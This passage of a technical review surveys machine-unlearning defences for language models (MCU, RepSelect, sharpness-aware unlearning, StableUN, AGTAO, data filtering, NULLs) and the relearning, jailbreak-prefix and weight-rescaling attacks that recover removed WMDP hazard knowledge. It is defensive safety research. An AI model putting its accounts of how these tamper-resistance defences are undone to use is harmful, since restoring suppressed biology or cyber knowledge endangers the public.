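Xiao and colleagues follow the same idea in Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which confines the forget loss to minor directions in a model's activations. They also offer a theory of why some changes are easier to reverse than others. MCU first uses principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2,\dots$ in the activations and order them by decreasing variance $\sigma_k^2$. The first few are the dominant components, and the rest are minor.

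Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original model, after unlearning, and after relearning. The recovery ratio along direction $k$ is

$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}\approx1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a positive constant. A ratio of 1 means that relearning has completely undone the change. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attack has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5% along the second, and it would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

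Like the formula for the two-weight model, this one describes a delay, and an attacker who trains for long enough could overcome it. Xiao and colleagues add a second argument for more lasting protection. Features in the minor components differ from text to text, so the gradients from an attacker's training examples largely cancel out along those directions. Related text therefore gives the attacker little information about the values needed for the forgotten facts. Both arguments treat the model as approximately linear around its original weights, and this approximation becomes less accurate as training moves the weights further.

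MCU removes the dominant components from the activations before it calculates the forget loss. The table gives its WMDP results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The base method is MLP Breaking, a forget loss from the CIR paper that pushes each MLP's output to be perpendicular to its original value. The attack is the Deeb and Roger test.

| Method | Cyber before attack | Cyber after attack | Biology before attack | Biology after attack |
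|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU made little difference on its own. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and because Xiao and colleagues are a separate group, their figures give independent support to Sondej and Yang's claims. The two versions with CIR stayed within a point of the original model's 65.1% on MMLU, while the versions without it lost between three and six points. Combining CIR with a sharpness-based method instead of MCU gave a better result in cybersecurity, 28.5% after the attack, but a worse one in biology, 31.4%.

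Two controls support the theory behind MCU. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after the attack, no better than CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. Xiao and colleagues then compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, and MCU still lowered post-attack accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

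They then gave the attacker the original model and trained the unlearned model to match its activations. With MCU, accuracy reached only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. This is a demanding test of a defence that alters activations, although anyone who already had the original model would not need the attack. None of the experiments includes a meta-learning method.

### The simulated attacker returns

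In June 2026, MUDMAN's first author brought back a small simulated attack in *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026). The method first trains a LoRA add-on for one pass through the forget set. With the add-on in place, it calculates the unlearning gradient for the whole set, filters it and applies it to the model in a single update, then discards the add-on. This amounts to one round of first-order meta-learning, whereas TAR runs 750.

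The filter weakens the dominant directions instead of deleting them. If $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of direction $v_i$ in the gradient and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 values used, the filtered activations are

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i$$

A direction ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its original size. The same filter applies to the gradients.

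RepSelect kept hazardous knowledge well suppressed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's average probability for each token of a correct biology answer fell from 16.0% to 1.7%, and ten passes of relearning raised it only to 3.3%. Adding five example questions and answers to the prompt raised an NPO model's accuracy from 13.9% to 51.1%, almost the undefended model's level, but left RepSelect's at 0.1%. Results for harmful behaviour were weaker. The probability of cruel answers about animals fell from 15.6% to 12.8%, then rose to 17.8% after relearning, which is higher than where it started but lower than for an undefended model after the same attack.

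One ablation removed the simulated attacker, a LoRA add-on. This made no difference on WMDP biology or cybersecurity, but it removed between 14% and 66% of the improvement over an undefended model on three other targets: facts about famous people, flattery of users, and cruelty to animals. Sondej and colleagues explain that a model shows its WMDP knowledge by default, so the gradient can target it without a simulated attack, while harmful tendencies are mostly suppressed and an attack has to bring them out first. This explanation doesn't obviously cover the facts about famous people, since the model normally answers questions about them too.

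The pattern is almost the reverse of MUDMAN's, in which meta-learning helped on WMDP and did nothing for cruelty. The dormant-circuit hypothesis could explain the WMDP half of the difference. MUDMAN updates the model many times, so it may switch circuits off along the way and need the copy to find them again. RepSelect calculates its whole update before changing the model, so no circuit goes dormant in the meantime. The cruelty results remain unexplained. The ablation is also only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because it measures how well the unlearning lasts, not which circuits are active.

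Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the filter works and relearns only along the directions that RepSelect changed. This attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. But as with MUDMAN, they had tuned RepSelect against a fixed fine-tuning attack, and an attacker who searched more widely might recover more.

### Whether meta-learning earns its cost

In MUDMAN, the simulated attacker adds very little computation. Each round needs five forward or backward passes, and removing the attacker would save only one. The searches also gave every version the same total computation, so where meta-learning improved the result, it did so without using more computation overall. RepSelect's version also needs little computation, since it takes one pass through a few hundred examples and a complete run finishes in 5 to 20 minutes.

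TAR's 64 attack steps per update are much harder to justify on this evidence. Selective updates produced most of MUDMAN's gain over its version of TAR, and CIR and MCU resisted relearning without any simulated attacks in training, while lowering MMLU scores far less than TAR did. But the methods were tested against different attacks on different models, and in TAR's experiments, longer simulations protected against longer attacks. Selective methods may still need such simulations to withstand an attacker who trains for thousands of steps or searches across learning rates.

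To settle this, researchers could compare three versions of one selective method, using the same total computation for each: one with no simulated attacker, one with an attacker trained once at the start, as in RepSelect, and one with an attacker retrained throughout, as in MUDMAN. They would need to record which circuits were active during unlearning, then attack all three versions with full fine-tuning and LoRA at many learning rates.

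## Defending against small changes to weights and activations, 2025 to 2026

A defender can also model the attacker as one small change to the weights, without simulating any fine-tuning. In a 2025 conference paper, Fan and colleagues treat relearning as a weight change of limited norm, chosen to raise the forget loss, which makes unlearning a min-max problem.

### From relearning to sharpness

Finding the worst possible change exactly would be a large optimisation problem in itself. Over a short distance, however, the forget loss is almost linear, so

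$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

Among all changes $\delta$ no longer than $\rho$, the one that raises this expression most has length $\rho$ and points along the gradient:

$$\delta^*=\rho v\quad\text{where}\quad v=\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert}$$

The defender shifts the weights by $\delta^*$, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the unshifted weights together with the ordinary retain gradient:

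$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)+\lambda\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\big]$$

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), applied only to the forget loss. Researchers developed SAM to help ordinary models do well on new data by looking for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the linear approximation shows what the defender is minimising:

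$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

The second term penalises steepness in the forget loss. If the attacker's loss is the negative of the forget loss, one attack step of size $\tau$ raises the forget loss by about $\tau\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert^2$, so halving the length of the gradient makes the first step a quarter as effective. The derivative of the penalty is $\rho Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss. $Hv$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the attacker moves along it, and Fan and colleagues argue that training drives it towards zero. The slope should then stay gentle for some distance beyond the released weights.

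SAM's update uses a first-order approximation that ignores how the direction of $v$ changes with $\theta$. The approximation loses much less accuracy here than in a simulated fine-tuning run, because $v$ already points in the steepest direction, so turning it slightly has no effect on the loss to first order in $\rho$.

In the two-weight model, with $p=1$ and $w=0$, the worst change of length 0.01 moves $w$ to 0.01. The derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to $p$ is then $-0.0099$, so the defender reduces $p$, which slows the attacker. A simulated three-step attack reveals the same weakness much more strongly, because the derivative at the end of the attack is $-0.109$, about eleven times as large.

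The argument applies only to changes shorter than $\rho$, which Fan and colleagues set to 0.01. Adam's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the combined change to seven billion weights has a length of about 0.84, or 84 times $\rho$. One such step moves the weights far outside the region that SAM covers, so any protection against a longer attack depends on the loss staying flat well beyond that region.

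Fan and colleagues plotted the loss around their models, and the surface looked smoother after SAM. But the plots follow two random directions, and in a space with billions of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the attacker's path. The plots are therefore weak evidence about relearning, and running the attacks is a better test.

### Results on WMDP and MUSE

Fan and colleagues unlearned the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B and fine-tuned the result on random samples from the forget set, averaging over five trials. They also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

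- Randomised smoothing averages the loss over random shifts in the weights, three per update in these experiments.
- A gradient penalty adds $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ to the loss directly.
- Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a short move along $v$.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several sets of weights saved late in training.

The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, so lower is better except in the MMLU column. The attacker makes one pass through the examples unless the heading gives another number.

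| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 37 | 41 |
| NPO + randomised smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| NPO + curvature regularisation | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
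| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 39 | 57 |

SAM gave the best or joint best result in every attack. When the attacker used 20 examples, SAM prevented most of the recovery. With 60 examples, the attacker regained about four-fifths as much accuracy above chance as it did against plain NPO. These attacks are very small, since a single pass through 60 examples takes at most 60 steps.

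New examples helped the attacker more than repetition did. The SAM model reached 41% after three passes through 20 examples and 55% after one pass through 60, although both involve the same amount of training. An attacker with a larger collection of hazardous text might therefore get considerably better results than these.

SAM's benefit also depended on the unlearning method. After 60 examples, gradient difference reached 64% without SAM and 56% with it, while RMU reached 64% and 60%. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller benefit to the fact that it changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can train all of them. Applying the simulated shift to layers 1 to 7, instead of only 5 to 7, improved RMU's resistance. RMU also kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, so the NPO models in the table had already lost a lot of MMLU accuracy to unlearning before SAM was added.

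The improvement on MUSE was smaller. After relearning, the model trained to forget the Harry Potter books scored 67.5 for word-for-word reproduction with plain NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 for the original model. On questions about the books, the scores were 45.3 and 38.3, compared with the original's 58.3. On news articles, SAM lowered the word-for-word score from 56.6 to 51.5, still close to the original's 58.3. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these attacks, with 75 to 125 examples in one place and 200 to 600 in another.

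In the Harry Potter experiment, raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 improved protection, lowering the word-for-word score after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0, but knowledge of the retained material also fell from 35.5 to 23.9. With $\rho=0.001$, the model reproduced slightly more text after relearning than a model trained with plain NPO.

SAM also helped against jailbreaks, although it only simulates changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues used an automated search to find prefixes that bring out the unlearned biology knowledge. These prefixes reversed much of the forgetting in plain NPO, but none in the versions with SAM and randomised smoothing. Measurements of the output suggest this is because plain NPO barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and a prompt that gets the model to start its answer normally can often get the rest. With smoothing, the predictions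 for those first tokens changed too.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning in other researchers' tests

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found that as they continued unlearning the Harry Potter books using NPO with SAM, the model's knowledge of the retained material dropped to almost nothing, much as it did with gradient ascent. They saw a similar collapse when they subjected the SAM model to relearning. Low recovery of the forgotten text is therefore less impressive when the model is also losing the knowledge it was meant to retain.

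Yan and colleagues kept SAM in their method, PRISM, and added a defence for the activations. They train a small classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text using the activations at one layer, including activations shifted to mislead it. They then train the language model, applying SAM's shift to its weights, until the classifier labels the forget text harmless. The classifier is meant to protect against jailbreaks, and the weight shift against relearning.

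Xiao and colleagues compared SAM with other methods using the Deeb and Roger test. They argue that SAM still separates forget text from retain text mainly along the dominant directions in a model's activations, where relearning easily reverses the change. If they are right, smoothing the forget loss does not move the changes to directions where an attacker would find them harder to undo.

Two other groups built their own versions. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests relearning on an image classifier with one pass through the forget set. With SAM, one of three unlearning methods regained three to seven fewer percentage points of accuracy. The benefit for the other two was less than two points, and in one test the version without SAM was slightly more resistant to relearning.

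In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reported stronger results in a different setting. They tried to stop models that describe pictures from mentioning objects that are not there. One of these models, LLaVA, originally did so in 49.4% of captions. An existing unlearning method lowered this to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples brought it back to 48.9%. With a SAM-style method, the rate was 34.4% before the same attack and 34.6% afterwards. The SAM-style method was much less stable on a second model, mPLUG-Owl, where the rate rose from 37.3% to 45.8%.

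### StableUN's two kinds of feedback

SAM checks one neighbouring point before each update. *Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StableUN, which checks several and also tests retained knowledge. StableUN can be added to gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and similar methods.

Each round makes a temporary model by taking one step of ordinary unlearning, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$. For the forgetting feedback, the defender makes two altered copies of this model and averages their forget losses. The alterations come at random from a list of four:

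- a SAM step of fixed length along the gradient;
- a step proportional to the gradient, which is therefore shorter where the loss is flat;
- Gaussian noise;
- an average of the last five sets of weights, which may move the model back towards what it knew earlier.

A high average means that small changes bring the forgotten material back. The remembering feedback is the temporary model's average loss on five batches of retained or general text, and it rises when the forgetting step has damaged other knowledge. Calling the two averages $F$ and $R$, the defender computes

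$$g_f=\nabla\big[\tfrac12\ell_f+\lambda_fF\big],\qquad g_r=\nabla\big[\tfrac12\ell_f+\lambda_rR\big]$$

with both weights normally at 0.5. When $g_f\cdot g_r$ is negative, the gradients conflict, and the defender replaces $g_f$ with

$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

before adding it to $g_r$ for the update. With $g_f=(-1,3)$ and $g_r=(2,0)$, for example, the product is $-2$. The projection changes $g_f$ to $(0,3)$, which no longer works against $g_r$. It doesn't separate forgetting from remembering completely, because $g_r$ contains half of the ordinary forgetting gradient.

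StableUN is bi-level in that its outer update depends on how a temporary model behaves after an inner optimisation step. That inner step is the defender's unlearning, as in *Learning to Unlearn*. The attack is represented only by small alterations made afterwards, and no step trains a model to recover the forgotten knowledge.

Wu and colleagues attacked their models with 20, 40 and 80 forget-set examples. They report that StableUN improved resistance by an average of 14.6% in biology and 10.1% in cybersecurity, and resistance to jailbreaks by 14.4%. On the Harry Potter task, adding StableUN to NPO reduced word-for-word recall after relearning from 43.8 to 15.2 and knowledge of the books from 39.6 to 18.4. It also slightly improved retained knowledge. On the news task, word-for-word recall fell from 46.7 to 21.5, but knowledge of the articles stayed at about 50.

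Wu and colleagues did not compare StableUN with NPO plus SAM. Their 65% reduction in word-for-word recall of Harry Potter is not directly comparable with the 14% that Fan and colleagues obtained on the same benchmark. The attacks clearly differed, since plain NPO reached 43.8 in one study and 67.5 in the other. The WMDP attacks differed even more. Forty examples raised plain NPO's accuracy by 35 points in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but by only five in Wu and colleagues' ablation study.

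Some of StableUN's most striking figures may come from broken models. With gradient ascent as the base method, relearning on 40 examples raised accuracy by 0.12 points with StableUN and 9.91 points without it. Before the attack, accuracy was exactly 24.36% at four perturbation sizes, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$. A model that chose the same letter for every question would produce this kind of result, and the sample answers from the StableUN model consist mostly of repeated commas. MMLU accuracy was 36.6% at the chosen perturbation size and close to chance at the largest. The same figures for this experiment also appear in two tables, one labelled biology and the other cybersecurity.

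The NPO ablation is more convincing. With StableUN, relearning raised accuracy by 1.2 points and MMLU accuracy was 45.4%. Without it, relearning raised accuracy by 5.0 points and MMLU accuracy was 46.8%. With only the forgetting feedback, relearning raised accuracy by just 0.5 points, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.6%, so the remembering feedback helps preserve MMLU accuracy. In a separate comparison using two base methods, the gradient projection raised MMLU accuracy by 4.6 and 1.9 points, while relearning became slightly easier with one method and slightly harder with the other.

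### Changing the activations

In latent adversarial training, the defender runs the forget text through the first part of the model, searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that brings back the forgotten answer, and trains the model not to produce that answer even when $\delta$ is applied.

A model that tolerates every small change to one layer's activations can also withstand some changes to its weights. If an attacker trains only the layers below that one, the training affects the layers above only by altering the activations they receive, which the model tolerates as long as the alterations stay small. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who trains the upper layers.

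Che and colleagues' tests give a reason for caution, because adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not improve its resistance to tampering.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, try to make this kind of training more stable and less damaging. Their method, also called AGTAO, solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\;\ell_f(h_f+\delta)+\ell_r(h_r)+\lambda_{\mathrm{AO}}\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AO}}$$

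where $h_f$ and $h_r$ are the activations on forget and retain text. The limit applies to each entry of $\delta$ separately. The inner loop takes four steps, each moving every entry by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the objective and then cutting back any entry that exceeds $\epsilon$. For models with seven billion weights, Li and colleagues apply the change at layer 10, which worked best in their tests. They suggest that this is about where the model starts to represent meaning.

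Simulating attacks from the start made training unstable, so AGTAO adds a gate. The gate blocks simulated attacks during the first pass through the data. After that, it allows them only when the length of the training gradient is below 60% of its value at the end of the first pass. On TOFU, the average of four memorisation measures was 0.01 with the gate and 0.60 without it.

The last term, adaptive orthogonality, discourages conflict between the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$:

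$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AO}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}&\text{if }g_f\cdot g_r<0\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

StableUN removes a conflict from the current update, while this penalty moves the model towards weights where the two gradients conflict less. On TOFU, the model's general usefulness was 0.59 with the penalty, 0.47 with a strict projection and 0.39 with neither. The penalty may also stop relearning from helping the retained abilities. A relearning gradient points roughly opposite to $g_f$, so it helps those abilities only when $g_f$ and $g_r$ conflict. SEAM goes further and makes relearning damage them.

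On WMDP cybersecurity, AGTAO lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, with MMLU at 58.3% compared with 58.1% originally. Latent adversarial training without AGTAO's additions reached 26.4%, with MMLU at 55.9%. It is harder to judge from the TOFU results whether AGTAO removed the knowledge. Its memorisation score was 0.01, compared with 0.29 for a model retrained without the fictitious authors, so AGTAO suppressed the answers well below the level of a model that had never seen them. A statistical test could easily distinguish the two models.

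Li and colleagues tested relearning on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained more than 60% of their accuracy within 20 steps, and those unlearned with AGTAO recovered more slowly than those unlearned with RMU or ordinary latent adversarial training. AGTAO also held up better when the weights were rounded to four bits. But models learn TOFU's invented facts by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can make facts much easier to erase. The low WMDP score therefore needs a separate relearning test.

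In an ablation of AGTAO without the simulated attack, the memorisation measure was 0.94, slightly above the original model's 0.91, so the remaining parts of the method had removed nothing. A similar loss with an ordinary retain term scored 0.20 in the main results. The attack was essential to AGTAO, but the ablation can't measure how much the attack improves the durability of forgetting that has already succeeded.

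### Cost per update

The number of gradients in the published algorithms is a rough measure of how much compute they need. The counts treat the gradients of the feedback terms as first-order, and the count for TAR assumes that the defender measures the loss at every fourth attack step.

| Method | Gradients for each update of the defended model |
|---|---|
| NPO with a retain term | 2 |
| NPO + SAM | 3 |
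| StableUN | 8 to 10 |
| AGTAO, gate closed | 2, plus the cost of the orthogonality penalty |
| AGTAO, gate open | The same, plus 4 passes through the upper layers |
| TAR | 81 |

SAM therefore needs about 50% more computation than NPO, and TAR's 64-step simulation needs 27 times as much per update as SAM. The gap is wider over a whole run, because Fan and colleagues made 125 updates with SAM and Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 with TAR. The totals are about 375 gradients for SAM and 61,000 for TAR, although the batch sizes may differ. SAM stores only the shift in the weights, whereas TAR's simulated attacker needs a copy of the model and an optimiser. A change to the activations takes up far less memory than either.

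The methods that use less compute have been tested much less against long attacks. Relearning attacks on the SAM models in the WMDP tests ran for at most 60 steps, and the largest attack on StableUN used 80 examples. TAR's developers and independent testers ran attacks of 500 to 1,000 steps, with several learning rates and with LoRA. Other researchers have tested SAM, and Che and colleagues tested latent adversarial training with up to 16 steps of fine-tuning, but the results for StableUN and AGTAO come from their own developers. A 500-step attack on NPO with SAM would take little more compute than the unlearning itself and would show how far the flat region extends.

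## Knowledge kept out of the model, and what can be proved about recovery, 2025 to 2026

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer training a new model can instead leave the material out, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the subject from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

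### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a filter removed documents related to the biology part of WMDP. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and the filter flagged documents containing at least two of those terms. The stronger version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker version added a check in the final phase, in which a small classifier processed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

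A keyword filter also discards harmless biology, which the researchers accepted to avoid missing anything hazardous. They found no loss of ability in other subjects. However, they trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on WMDP biology, so it had less hazardous knowledge than the Llama models used in most unlearning experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues' main attack fine-tuned each model on the forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of defences added after training. In their own experiments, they compared filtering with representation rerouting, with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it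 requires a lot of computation and did poorly in independent tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid rerouting but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP biology, so two of the tests made guessing harder. One kept only the 868 questions that other language models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. An attack that makes small changes to the internal activations was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden, so it may have taught the models to guess better.

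Filtering gives no protection when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

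They also tried adding false biology to the training text, expecting it to slow relearning further. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. They suspect that the models still learned enough about biology from the false documents to guess better.

### Confining each source to its own neurons

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to exclude before training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, train on everything but design the model so that the developer can later switch off what it learned from a particular source. Their models, called NULLs, divide each MLP's neurons into a shared backbone that is always active and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source activates its own small random subset of the pool.

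Training does not specify which facts belong in the sinks. The backbone receives updates from every document, and these can overwrite a fact that occurs in only one source. That source's sinks receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn the fact first. The prediction error on it then shrinks, leaving little error signal to train the backbone on the same fact. Facts shared by many sources accumulate in the backbone.

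One experiment used a billion-parameter model and treated each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active per article. Replacing an article's sinks with those of the most similar article removed facts found only in the original article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones.

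To test relearning, Ghosal and colleagues trained another billion-weight model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned the model on part of the books, and measured how well it predicted the rest. Its learning curve closely followed that of a model trained on the web text alone. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO regained the material within ten steps. On four general benchmarks, a NULLs model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

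This evidence is more relevant to a company that hosts its model than to one that releases the weights, because switching off a sink leaves the knowledge in the file, and anyone who has the file can switch the sink on again. Before an open release, the developer would have to set those neurons' weights to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe but did not do in their experiments. Each Wikipedia article uses 1.25% of the pool, and the selections overlap, so deleting 55 articles this way would remove about half the pool and damage the model's memory of everything else. The damage might be much smaller with a few thousand large sources. Ghosal and colleagues also name two open problems: handling removal requests that don't match a source defined before training, and fine-tuning such a model into an assistant without mixing the sources together again.

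Matching a model that never saw the data still leaves open how long either model would resist relearning.

### Recovery time and what a guarantee has to bound

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether the absence of information can guarantee slow relearning. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, also led the work on RepNoise. Their October paper defines recovery time as the number of updates a stated attack needs to bring its expected loss down to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

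$$\tau_\epsilon(\theta;a)=\min\{t\geq0:\;\mathbb{E}[\ell_a(\theta_t)]\leq\epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, and $\ell_a$ the loss on the attacker's data. The attack $a$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step-size rule, and how the attacker samples the data. The average is over the randomness in the attack. If the loss never reaches $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite.

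A guarantee takes some measurement $\gamma(\theta)$ of the released model and turns it into a minimum recovery time $B$ for every attack in a collection $\mathcal{A}$:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\leq\;\inf_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\tau_\epsilon(\theta;a)$$

If the loss starts above $\epsilon$, every attack needs at least one update, so the guarantee is informative only when $B$ is greater than one. Rosati and colleagues show that information measures alone cannot provide such a bound. Their argument relies on many different sets of weights computing the same function.

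### The same function with a different learning speed

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, each attention head decides how much one token should influence another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. The weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce these vectors. Multiplying $W_Q$ by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing $W_K$ by $\alpha$ leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, because the two changes cancel.

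Its training behaviour does change. The gradient for the enlarged query weights is $1/\alpha$ times its former size, and a given change in those weights has only $1/\alpha$ times its former effect. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rates are therefore

$$\eta_Q=\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2},\qquad \eta_K=\alpha^2\eta$$

With $\alpha=8$, the keys learn 64 times as fast as before and the queries 1/64 as fast. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of its gradient, so with Adam the factors would be about 8. The rescaling takes a single pass through the matrices and requires no data or training.

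Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. The attacker trained all the weights with plain gradient descent on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, in one pass of 293 updates. The researchers tested the models on another 100 questions and averaged each result over three runs.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Median updates to first reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, test questions |
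|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's apparent resistance. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge from it.

On the test questions, the unfiltered model led the filtered one by 14.7 points before rescaling and by 6.0 afterwards, so rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap. This estimate is rough, because 100 questions give a standard error of about five points, and the three runs used the same questions and differed only in the order of the training examples.

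Rosati and colleagues also did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, although their own reasoning calls for it. An attacker can choose the best $\alpha$ for any model, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Filtering might still delay the attack in that comparison.

Their introduction describes the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* as merely an artefact of how the developers wrote the weights. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this attack budget, and say that filtering may still be useful. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. O'Brien and colleagues' attack trained the model on scientific text for 10,000 steps and was evaluated with tests designed to exclude guessing, while this attack trained the model on the same kind of question as the test. The filtered model's score of 45.3% is no better than choosing the longest answer. The experiment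 does establish that a difference in recovery time between two models need not reflect a difference in what they know.

### Why zero information guarantees so little

The general theorem follows from the same idea. Let $T_g(\theta)$ be a version of the model with rescaled weights and the same outputs, where $g$ identifies the rescaling. Suppose a measurement $\gamma$ has the same value for all these versions. A valid guarantee based on $\gamma$ then promises the same minimum recovery time for each of them, including the fastest, so

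$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\leq\;\inf_g\,\tau_\epsilon\big(T_g(\theta);a\big)$$

Mutual information is a measurement of this kind, because a reversible change to the weights neither adds nor destroys information. A developer therefore cannot use it to guarantee that recovery will be slower than it is for the fastest rescaled version. The theorem still allows a useful guarantee if recovery is slow for every version.

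A small example shows that zero mutual information between a model's output and the correct answer does not by itself prevent recovery. Let the input $X$ be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, let the correct answer be $Y=X$, and let the model's output be $aX$ with a single weight $a$. The developer releases the model with $a=0$, so its output is always 0 and $I(Y;aX)=0$. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, and its slope at $a=0$ is $-1$. One gradient descent update with a step size of 1 gives $a=1$, and the model's output is then correct for every input.

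The example also covers filtering. If the developer never trained on the harmful dataset $D_h$, the released weights are independent of it and $I(D_h;\theta)=0$. The model can also contain other weights, trained on safe data, that the attack does not change. Both measures of information are zero, and recovery takes one update. Any lower bound on the number of updates that applies to all models with zero information can therefore be at most one.

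Adding another weight shows that a model with zero information can also prevent recovery by gradient descent. Let the output be $abX$, essentially the earlier two-weight model with $p$ and $w$. If the model is released with $a=0$ and $b=1$, recovery takes one step, but if $a=b=0$, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. Both versions satisfy the same removal objective perfectly. The second would not stop an attacker who first nudges $b$ away from zero.

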